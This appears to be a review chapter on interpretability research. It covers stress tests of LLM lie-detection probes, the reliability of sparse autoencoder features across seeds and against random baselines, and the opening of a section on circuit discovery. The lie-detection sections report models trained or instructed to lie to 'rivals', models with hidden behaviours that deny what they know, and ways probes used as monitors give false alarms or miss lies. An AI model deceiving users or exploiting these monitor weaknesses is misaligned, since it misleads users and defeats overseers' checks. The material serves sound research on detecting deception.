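*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on replies in which three open models played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard. The dataset has 8,916 replies, half from the characters and half from the ordinary assistant answering the same questions. In the paper, a reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie.

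In the first comparison, each reply follows the prompt that produced it. A probe can succeed by recognising the persona prompt, since every false reply follows one and no true reply does. In the second, both replies follow the same persona prompt, which removes this cue. It also reverses two other cues, because a model told to be a flat-earther is less likely to give the true answer and would disobey the prompt by giving it.

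They built three further tests, each of which sets truth against one confound:

- **Likelihood:** the model sees a quiz that awards points for wrong answers and a record of earlier rounds answered mostly wrongly. The next wrong answer is then far more probable than the right one.
- **Persona belief:** the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
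- **Compliance:** an instruction demands square brackets. For 7 + 6, the correct answer comes in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong answer in square ones, "[11]".

The table gives the AUROC for ranking true replies above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false replies higher.

| Probe | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
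|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Simple facts plus forced wrong answers (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

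Did-You-Lie, a method by Cooney and colleagues, prompts the model to answer whether it has just lied and reads the activations at that answer. The DolusChat probe is trained on true and false replies to the same prompt. The "simple facts" probe is trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words.

To train their new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions whose prompts force a wrong answer. For example, one prompt says to always answer "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" counts as the honest answer, although it disobeys the prompt and the model gives it less than 1% of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The training data also includes facts about chemical elements, but leaving these out hardly changes the probe's scores, so the forced wrong answers seem to explain the improvement.

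The probe's perfect scores on likelihood and compliance were expected, because its training data was designed to break the links between truth and those two properties. The persona results are better evidence, because the replies are free-form sentences on subjects the probe never saw in training. The AUROC is 0.976 when both replies follow a persona prompt and 0.978 when both follow the ordinary assistant's prompt, where the true reply is the likely and compliant one. The probe's ranking therefore holds whether likelihood and compliance favor the true reply or the false one.

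The three tests must miss some further confound, because on the newer model Gemma 4, Did-You-Lie scored at least 0.99 on all of them but only 0.171 with a shared persona prompt. DolusChat shows the opposite pattern on Llama, where it fails the compliance test almost completely but the persona prompt hardly affects it. Choosing the wrong brackets may have little in common with refusing to play a character. The new probe also has weak spots, such as the wizard persona on Gemma 3, where its AUROC with a shared prompt was 0.693.

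### False statements without deception

Researchers can also test a probe on responses that have the outward signs of lying but involve no deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested both Goldowsky-Dill probes this way in *Position*, a paper arguing that research on humanlike misalignment needs stronger evidence. In their examples, the model is sarcastic, plays a game called "Wrong Answers Only", recites a liar's line as an actor, or translates a lie into Spanish. The model isn't fooling anyone in these examples, so they count it as a false positive whenever a probe flags one as deceptive.

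The two probes had false-positive rates between 87% and 100% in the sarcasm, wrong-answers and recital tests, but below 36% in the translation and paraphrase tests. An actor's recital and a translation can both repeat somebody else's lie, so a false sentence alone doesn't explain the difference. The recital prompt also gives the model a part to play, which may trigger the probes.

The rates were also below 36% when the model played an alien visiting Earth, but there may have been few falsehoods to detect, since the alien in the published example correctly names Russia as the largest country. When the model played a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the replies and the instruction probe flagged 4%, so two probes that are supposed to measure the same thing disagreed about nearly every reply.

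Gupta and colleagues call the peasant's false beliefs honest because they belong to the character. Von Klinski and colleagues would call the same sentences lies because they contradict what the ordinary assistant says, and because a user receives the same misinformation either way. It isn't obvious which definition is right here, and no probe can satisfy both. The new probe presumably detects falsehoods that the model could have avoided. It learned to label obedient wrong answers as lies, so it would probably flag "Wrong Answers Only" too. That is useful for catching misinformation, but it isn't the same as detecting an intention to deceive.

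The false-positive rates also do not show whether a probe gives real lies higher scores than sarcasm. If it does, a stricter threshold would help, even if the probe flags all sarcasm at the current one. Testing this requires comparing the scores of sarcastic replies and real lies.

### When two targets have the same labels

The confounds discussed so far coincide with lying imperfectly, or only in some of the data. Jayabahu studies the extreme case, in which two possible targets have identical labels throughout training. In a small game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

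Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on conversations with allies only, because those are the ones in which the model is honest. In every one of them, the true bit is also the answer that the model is supposed to give. A probe trained to read the bit and a probe trained to read the expected answer get identical examples with identical labels, so they are the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Suppose that the probe has in fact learned the expected answer:

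| Who asks | Secret bit | Expected answer | Probe's output | Correct about the bit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

As a truth probe, it is 100% accurate with allies and 0% accurate with rivals. Testing it on more conversations with allies wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would score perfectly on them under either interpretation.

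It is tempting to read the 0% as a sign that a deceptive model has erased or hidden the truth. But if the probe's output had no relation to the secret bit, it would be right about half the time. To be wrong every time, it needs as much information as it needs to be right every time, and reversing its output for rivals would make it perfect. The same holds for AUROC. With rivals, the expected answer is always the opposite of the bit, so changing the target swaps the two groups that the AUROC compares:

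$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. Each prompt assigned new letters to 0 and 1 so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the output symbol. At the last layer, truth probes trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals over three training runs. The same probes scored 0.994 when they were tested against the expected answer instead of the truth. Truth probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations.

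These mixed probes can't have worked by combining the expected answer with the identity of the person asking. The bit is 1 when the answer is 1 and an ally asks, or when the answer is 0 and a rival asks. This is the exactly-one-of-two pattern that no straight line can separate, so the activations must contain the bit in some other form. (The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. That limits what one can say about why they did better, but the bit is recoverable either way.)

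The recovered bit may simply be copied from the prompt, which states it outright. A mixed probe can already read it at layer 4. In a harder version, the model must compare two numbers to work out the bit, and a mixed probe on Gemma stays at chance up to layer 16 before rising to 1.000. Simple copying is therefore unlikely to explain the result in that version, but none of the models Jayabahu tested lied reliably in it. The result also doesn't show that the model uses the recovered direction, since activations can contain information the model doesn't use.

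Training on allies doesn't determine what the probe measures, so it doesn't always produce the reversal. Two other reward-trained models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes still ranked rival cases mostly correctly, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In Jayabahu's most direct demonstration, Llama-3.1-8B was instructed to lie to rivals. Two probes trained with different wordings of the instruction both classified every held-out ally case correctly, but on the same rival cases, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

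Other researchers have reported probes that score below chance in more realistic settings, including an average AUROC of 0.376 after reward-based training. Jayabahu claims that a low score alone can't show that a model no longer represents the truth, but doesn't claim that aliasing caused those failures.

Partial aliasing is measurable. Researchers who compare an honest instruction with a deceptive one can check how often "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied". If the two instructions are equally common and the model lies at rate $d_h$ under the honest one and $d_d$ under the deceptive one, then the agreement is

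$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_h) + d_d\big].$$

Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of cases when instructed to be honest and in 68.8% when instructed to lie, so the instruction matched the model's behavior in 78.5% of cases. Only the other 21.5% can show whether a probe detects the instruction or the lie. A more obedient model produces fewer of these mismatches. At 99% agreement, a researcher who needs 25 mismatches has to collect about 2,500 trials, and at 100% no number of trials is enough. The remedy is the same as for evaluation awareness, where testing every combination of context and format separated two causes that usually occur together.

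### Whether more data can settle the question

Levinstein and Herrmann expect more varied training data to produce better probes, but they don't think a shortage of examples fully explains the failure on negated sentences. They also have a conceptual worry that supervised training favours any feature that fits the labels, including features that correlate with truth only in the training data. For instance, a probe trained on textbook facts can't distinguish "true" from "widely asserted". Popular errors and little-known truths would separate the two, but for the questions that matter most, the researcher may not know the right label.

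One reply is that researchers can remove the confounds they can name. Negated statements and forced wrong answers each fixed a specific failure, and the fixes carried over to new material. This answers much of the practical objection but not the general one, because a finite set of examples always leaves some other feature that fits, as the unexplained Gemma 4 result illustrates. But every measuring instrument has this problem, and people still trust thermometers after enough varied tests. The objection becomes serious when nobody can obtain the test cases that would separate the remaining candidate features, as with a monitor looking for a kind of lie that nobody has yet caught.

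Another reply avoids the notion of belief. Von Klinski and colleagues define the model's default belief by sampling five answers from the ordinary assistant and keeping only questions that it answers correctly. This gives clear labels, but only for questions the model answers correctly when asked, so we can learn little from the definition about what a model would conceal from everyone. Levinstein and Herrmann consider it a largely empirical question whether models have beliefs, and they reject several arguments that models can't have any.

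Cooney and colleagues tried to test detectors on models that hold the relevant belief. They trained 13 models with hidden behaviours and checked the models' written reasoning for the belief. One model, for example, writes in its reasoning that the user is female, uses matching French word endings, and then denies knowing the user's gender. The detectors were scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so guessing gives 0.50. When a prompt told the original models to lie, the two activation probes and a detector based on answer probabilities had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained models, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65.

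A language model that judged the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the tested model's beliefs. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular. Showing that a model secretly believes something already means detecting a lie, so a test can only include lies that some method can catch.

### Using a detector with known errors

Cooney and colleagues judge that the strong hope for lie detectors, supporting claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability", is far from achievable. They consider it plausible that a detector can meet a weaker hope and serve as one auditing tool among several, even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying. Gupta and colleagues similarly accept that weak evidence can justify monitoring, because missing a real danger may do more harm than a false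 alarm, but they don't want researchers to describe such evidence as settled.

The weak hope is reasonable when somebody checks the replies that the probe flags. Suppose one reply in a thousand is a lie, and the probe catches 73.2% of lies with a false-positive rate of 1%. Among a million replies, it flags 732 lies and 9,990 honest replies, so about 7% of the flagged replies are lies. A flag alone is therefore a poor basis for accusing a model of lying, but checking flagged replies finds lies far more often than checking replies at random, of which 0.1% are lies.

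The calculation assumes that the error rates also apply to the replies being monitored, but the sarcasm and recital results suggest that they often don't. If 1% of the million replies are harmless role-play and the probe flags 90% of those, they add about 9,000 false alarms, nearly doubling the total. An operator can discover this by checking a sample of the alarms and recording separate rates for fiction, jokes, translation and ordinary questions.

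The share of lies that the probe misses is much harder to measure. In the example, the probe misses 268 lies among about 989,000 unflagged replies. A reviewer would have to read about 3,700 of these replies to find one lie, and would also have to recognise it.

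## Sparse autoencoder features against random baselines and across seeds

Any confound in a probe's training labels carries over to the probe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this problem because it is trained without labels, and researchers name its features afterward. But those names can be wrong, and a second training run can produce a different dictionary of features.

### Training an SAE and naming its features

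The idea behind SAEs is the superposition hypothesis. It says that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving each concept a direction and using only a few of them at once. An SAE looks for those directions. Given an activation vector $h$, an encoder computes the coefficients $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

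The function $f$ sets most coefficients to zero, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions of the features. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\big].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

Suppose that $h = (3,4)$ and the dictionary contains the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The SAE can write $h$ as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is $7\lambda$ with two features and $5\lambda$ with one, so training favours the single feature. This is true whether $(0.6,0.8)$ represents one concept in the network or two concepts that often occur together.

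Newer versions control sparsity more directly. TopK keeps the $k$ largest coefficients for each input, BatchTopK keeps $k$ per input on average, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Researchers usually judge the reconstruction by its explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always predicting the average activation.

An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, so a language model usually describes them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) collected up to 15 passages that activated each feature most strongly and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, what the passages had in common. They then gave the model its description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and asked it which ones did. The feature's automatic interpretability score is the share of correct answers, so guessing would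 score 50% on average.

A name chosen this way can depend on the text the researcher searches. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly could suggest one simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. The same happened with directions that combine several neurons, so SAE features are probably at risk too. The illusion arose partly because common text collections cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences. For example, a unit that responds to any list of surnames might look like a "football line-up" feature in sports news and a "law firm" feature in court records.

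The automatic score doesn't rule this out if the test passages come from the same collection as those used to name the feature. A better check is to name the feature using one collection and score the name on another.

A feature's name can mislead even if it fits every passage where the feature is active, because it may also fit passages where the feature is inactive. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with "s" that doesn't activate on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. Someone using the first feature to detect words starting with "s" would miss "short".

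### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Researchers have used three kinds of null test on SAEs, each of which replaces something different:

| Test | What the researchers replace | What they keep |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | The network's learned weights | The architecture, the text and the way of training SAEs |
| Planted features | The network's activations, with artificial ones built from known features | The way of training SAEs |
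| Frozen SAE | The learned encoder or decoder of the SAE | The trained network, the text and the measures of quality |

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the trained weights of Pythia models, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they drew all the weights at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. Another version kept the trained token embeddings and randomized the other weights, and a third used the weights that Pythia had before training. As a control, they kept the trained network but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector.

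For each SAE, a language model described 100 features. It was then given passages with certain words marked and judged from the description whether those words activated the feature. In the largest model, the AUROC was about the same for the trained and random networks, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower than the trained one, and an earlier study of single-layer networks also found a clear difference. Trained and random networks therefore often, but not always, get similar scores.

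The control suggests that, as with probes, this happens because a random network still gives each word a consistent vector. So an SAE can assign a feature to "serendipity", and a language model can describe that feature correctly, even though the network has learned nothing.

The dictionaries themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens in its strongest passages, using the same entropy formula that Hedström and colleagues applied to heat maps. A feature that responds to a single token scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens scores $\log 8 \approx 2.1$. In the trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random networks it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. (High entropy alone isn't a good sign, since the control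 with random vectors also had it.)

This test therefore counts against using the interpretability score as evidence that a network has learned something, but not against SAEs themselves. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may correctly describe the little a random network does, which is mostly to pass on the sparse structure of language.

### Planting 3,200 known features

Testing whether SAEs recover the right features requires activations whose features are known. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They gave each SAE 3,200 features and set it to use about 20 at once, matching how the data were generated. They measured the cosine between each original direction and the closest direction in the SAE.

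When all planted features were equally common, three of the four architectures explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK, the fourth architecture, recovered 99.9%.

In a more realistic version, some features were active in 6% of the samples and others in about one in 300,000. All four architectures explained 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a nested design called Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

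An SAE that recovers only 7% to 9% of the features can still find most of what is active at any moment, if the features it finds are the common ones. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. This doesn't apply to the first version, in which every feature was equally common and three architectures still missed nearly all of them.

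Unlike the random-network test, this one counts against the SAEs, because a correct answer existed and the dictionary was large enough to contain it. It also counts against explained variance, which did not reveal the failure. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike concepts in real text. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. With 20 active features, its average best cosine was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three.

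### Freezing part of the SAE at random values

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Nobody knows the true features there, so they compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
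- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate each feature stay random, apart from a learned threshold, and the decoder learns.

Besides explained variance and interpretability, the researchers used two measures of whether features isolate concepts. Sparse probing picks the one feature that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new examples. Causal editing replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

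The paper's summary compares ordinary SAEs with the best frozen version on each measure. The frozen versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single frozen version achieved all of these. For BatchTopK with about 160 active features, the full results were as follows:

| | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
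|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder came closest overall, but it is a doubtful null model. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,v,$$

where $u$ is the random start and $v$ is any direction perpendicular to it. If training sets $v$ to a true feature of the network, the cosine between $d$ and that feature is 0.6. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of being within 0.8 of a given feature. This rules out close alignment, but it leaves room for a great deal of learning.

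The researchers chose the soft-frozen SAE because ordinary SAEs also stay near their starting values early in training. After 5% of its training, one ordinary SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, although most of its directions had hardly moved. The soft-frozen SAE may therefore do well because it is nearly an ordinary SAE, which leaves open how much an ordinary SAE needs to learn about directions. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, sparse probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

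A simpler explanation for the high interpretability score is that the encoder can still learn sensible patterns when the decoder is frozen or soft-frozen. A feature's name describes when it is active, and the encoder determines that. The frozen encoder is therefore the fairer null model for names, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on causal editing, because it changes none of the intended facts and preserves all the others. The ordinary SAE scored 0.22 above this baseline, and the frozen decoder scored 0.05 above it. In a later layer of Gemma and in a layer of Llama-3-8B, the ordinary SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and nearly all the frozen ones scored between 0.48 and 0.52. These scores are probably similar because none of the SAEs edited much.

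Across two models and three layers, the ordinary SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Three seeds per SAE are too few for the remaining comparisons to show that the two kinds are equally good.

Even so, the results count against sparse probing as a measure of what an SAE has learned. Freezing the decoder or encoder should have prevented most of that learning, yet the score fell by at most 0.08 in the table. Some features will fit a concept by luck when the best is chosen from 73,728, as some voxels did in the salmon study. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the measures and not as a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training the three frozen versions alongside any new SAE and looking at the gap between the frozen and fully trained versions on each measure separately,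 which would show what training adds much better than the raw scores do.

### Matching features between training runs

A researcher can also retrain the SAE with a new seed and look for the same features. Unlike retraining an image classifier, this leaves the network being explained unchanged, so if the two dictionaries disagree, the cause can't be that the network learned a different solution.

To compare dictionaries $A$ and $B$, researchers usually find the best match for each feature direction $d_i^A$,

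$$m_i = \max_j \frac{d_i^A \cdot d_j^B}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert\,\lVert d_j^B\rVert},$$

and count the feature as shared if $m_i$ is at least 0.7. Some studies also require one-to-one matches, so that two features can't claim the same partner.

Paulo and Belrose drew attention to the problem by training SAEs on the same data with different seeds. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, report that Paulo and Belrose found a matching rate of about 30% for large SAEs. At that rate, most features in one large SAE would be missing from another trained with a different seed.

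The rate can be much lower or much higher. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) trained an SAE with 1,024 features on a network that designs molecules. The average best match between seeds was 0.237, compared with 0.214 for random dictionaries of the same size.

Without the random baseline, 0.237 could be mistaken for weak but real agreement, because the best match among random directions also has a cosine of about 0.2. Two random directions in 256 dimensions have a cosine that averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{256} \approx 0.06$. The best match is the largest of 1,024 such cosines, which is usually more than three standard deviations above the average. This chance level rises with the size of the dictionary and falls with the number of dimensions.

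A small group of features is reproducible, which the average doesn't show. About 2.7% of the features had a match above 0.5 and about 1% had one above 0.7, which would be roughly 28 and 10 features out of 1,024. No pair in the random dictionaries reached either level.

A single run would not have suggested this. In the run that A S and colleagues describe, separate features responded almost only to molecules containing iodine, chlorine, bromine or fluorine, which made the features easy to name. Other seeds may also produce iodine detectors but with different decoder directions, which matching by decoder direction would miss. Comparing which molecules activate the features would show whether that happens.

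Venhoff and colleagues got the opposite result with a deliberately small SAE. They averaged the activations of a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model over each sentence of its written reasoning. They then trained an SAE with 15 features to sort the sentences into types. Over five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched, and the mean cosine was 0.886. By the calculation above, the best of 15 random directions would have a cosine below 0.05 in a space of 1,536 dimensions, the size of a smaller model in the study.

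That baseline is too generous, because real activations aren't spread evenly over all directions. A fairer baseline would draw random directions with the same covariance as the activations, as Korznikov and colleagues did for some of their frozen SAEs. But this baseline is unlikely to come close to 0.886 on 15 features.

Dictionary size affects how consistent features are across runs. A dictionary of fifteen features has room only for the broadest differences between sentences, so every run finds roughly the same ones. With thousands of features, one run may have a single feature for "bank" while another has separate features for investment banks and river banks. The small dictionary is stable partly because it leaves out such distinctions, so its stability is not a reason to trust a large one.

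The number of features active at once probably matters too. The molecule SAE could use 64 features on average to rebuild a vector of 256 numbers. This constraint is loose, so many different dictionaries may satisfy it about equally well.

### What the unstable features have in common

A single matching rate doesn't show which features reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different initialisation. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. On average, a feature reappeared in around 75% of the other SAEs.

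This is a far better result than 30%, even though the dictionary is large. The researchers changed only the initialisation and kept the data in the same order, which may have helped. Increasing the number of active features from 32 to 80 raised the share of unstable features from 5% to 12%. The standard SAE, which penalises coefficients, had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less well. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

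The unstable features activated less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions and 11% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

Taken together, the unstable features were more reproducible than they were individually. The main directions spanned by the unstable features of one SAE described those of another almost as well as the other's own main directions did. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one run learns the three directions

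$$(1,0,0),\quad (0,1,0),\quad (0,0,1),$$

and another learns

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\quad \tfrac13(-1,2,2),\quad \tfrac13(2,-1,2).$$

The directions in each set are perpendicular and span three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is $2/3$, below the 0.7 needed for a match. The matching rate is therefore zero, even though the two sets can describe the same vectors.

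Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the region they shared.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the evidence from the artificial data. The unstable features spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, as measured by effective rank. A random subspace of that size would capture, on average, 60% of a vector's squared length, so a good deal of overlap is expected by chance. The close direction-by-direction agreement between runs is more informative. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the mechanism is a sufficient explanation, but that they haven't proved it accounts for every unstable feature.

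### When the average is steady and the features are not

Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, show that an average can hide differences between seeds in individual features. They planted 384 features in 100 dimensions, trained SAEs with three seeds, and recorded each planted feature's cosine with its closest SAE direction. The average cosine was similar for all three seeds (0.902, 0.907 and 0.901), but at a strict threshold of 0.927, 55% of the features were recovered by at least one seed and missed by at least one other.

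The three seeds recovered 25%, 33% and 22% of the features at that threshold. If each seed had picked its features independently of the others, the expected share recovered by some seeds but not all would be

$$1 - (0.75 \times 0.67 \times 0.78) - (0.25 \times 0.33 \times 0.22) \approx 0.59.$$

The observed 55% is close to this, so knowing which features one seed recovered says little about which ones the next will recover.

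Most of the disagreement between seeds comes from the threshold, which lies just above the average cosine of about 0.90, so small changes in cosine move many features across it. At a threshold of 0.8, every seed recovered 97% or 98% of the features, so few features can have been recovered by some seeds and missed by others. Thresholds caused the same problem for the teams that analysed brain scans. Reporting each feature's cosine, or the results at several thresholds, would avoid it.

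This preprint is by two independent researchers, Tajfar and Tajfar, who state that AI agents drafted the proofs, code and text. They used only toy models and artificial data, so the 55% isn't an estimate for language models. But the main point is simple arithmetic, which readers can check using the published rates for the three seeds.

### How far one can defend SAE features

One defence is that the stable features matter most. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random groups of features and measured how much worse the SAE's reconstruction became, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next word from it. They deleted four times as many unstable features, to make up for these being less common, but this still did much less damage than deleting stable ones.

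When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, but the features' automatic descriptions could still score well. In this case, retraining the SAEs was a better way to check whether features came from a trained network than reading their descriptions.

The masking result is an average over ordinary text, so a feature that is active on one token in a million has almost no effect on it. That feature may be the one an auditor most needs to find if it marks the password that switches on a hidden behaviour. The planted-feature test suggests that SAEs are worst at finding rare features.

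Gerasimov and colleagues also made dictionaries more stable. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one. The method requires several training runs, and it doesn't help with features that most runs miss.

The other defence is that two different dictionaries can both be right. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Bhalla and others, who argue that a concept occupying several dimensions can have several valid sets of SAE directions. In the same way, a screen mixes red, green and blue while a printer mixes cyan, magenta and yellow, but both can produce most of the same colours, so the mismatch doesn't make either set unreliable. Barez and colleagues similarly advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid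 approximate decomposition rather than as the true features.

This defence seems right for features that share a reproducible subspace, but accepting it means no longer talking about SAE features as the network's basic units, as is common. If red and cyan are both artefacts of how one chose to describe colour, then finding a "cyan" feature doesn't show that cyan is one of those units. The defence also doesn't cover features whose subspace fails to reappear.

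Whether seed instability matters therefore depends on the claim. Suppose an engineer finds a direction labelled "legal citation", adds it to the activations, and the model starts citing cases, while random directions of the same length have no such effect. This result holds even if no other SAE contains the direction, because it concerns one fixed vector in one fixed network, and the seed affected only how the engineer found that vector. Similarly, a feature that works well as a detector on new text is still a good detector if other SAEs don't contain it.

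A claim that the network itself has a distinct feature for legal citations needs more evidence. The feature should reappear in most runs, at a rate well above that of random dictionaries, and it shouldn't appear as readily in a network with random weights. If only the subspace reappears, the claim should be limited to the subspace.

Claims that an SAE has captured all of a network's features are the least secure. Finding no deception feature in one SAE is little evidence about whether the network represents deception. Another seed might have produced such a feature, and three of the four architectures missed more than 90% of the planted features when the features' frequencies varied. Barez and colleagues suggest that supervised methods such as probes may be more reliable for a specific concept, but these methods need labels, which may be confounded.

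## How stable discovered circuits are

A circuit is supposed to show how parts of a network work together to produce one behaviour, whereas a dictionary of features only lists the parts. Finding a circuit takes many decisions, and different decisions can lead to different circuits for the same behaviour in the same network.

### From a behaviour to a circuit

Circuit discovery usually has five steps:

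1. **Choose a behaviour** and collect prompts that show it. A common choice is indirect object identification, as when GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John … John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
2. **Write a contrasting prompt** for each one, for example the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John".
3. **Score every connection** by how much it matters to the difference between the two prompts.
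4. **Combine the scores** over all prompts and keep the connections with the highest scores.
5. **Switch off everything else** and check whether the remaining circuit still behaves like the full network.

The most direct way to score a connection is patching. The researcher runs the network on the original prompt $x$, but gives one connection $e$ the value it would have had on the contrasting prompt $x'$. In the notation of Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, the score is

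$$S(e) = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x)),$$

where $M_e$ is the value that the connection carries and $Y$ measures the output, such as the network's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". If this difference is 3.0 normally and 1.0 after patching, the connection scores −2.0.

Patching is slow because it takes separate runs for every connection and every prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections in the usual way of counting, so 100 prompts need about 6.5 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates all the scores at once by multiplying the change in each connection's value by the gradient of the output. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does for images.

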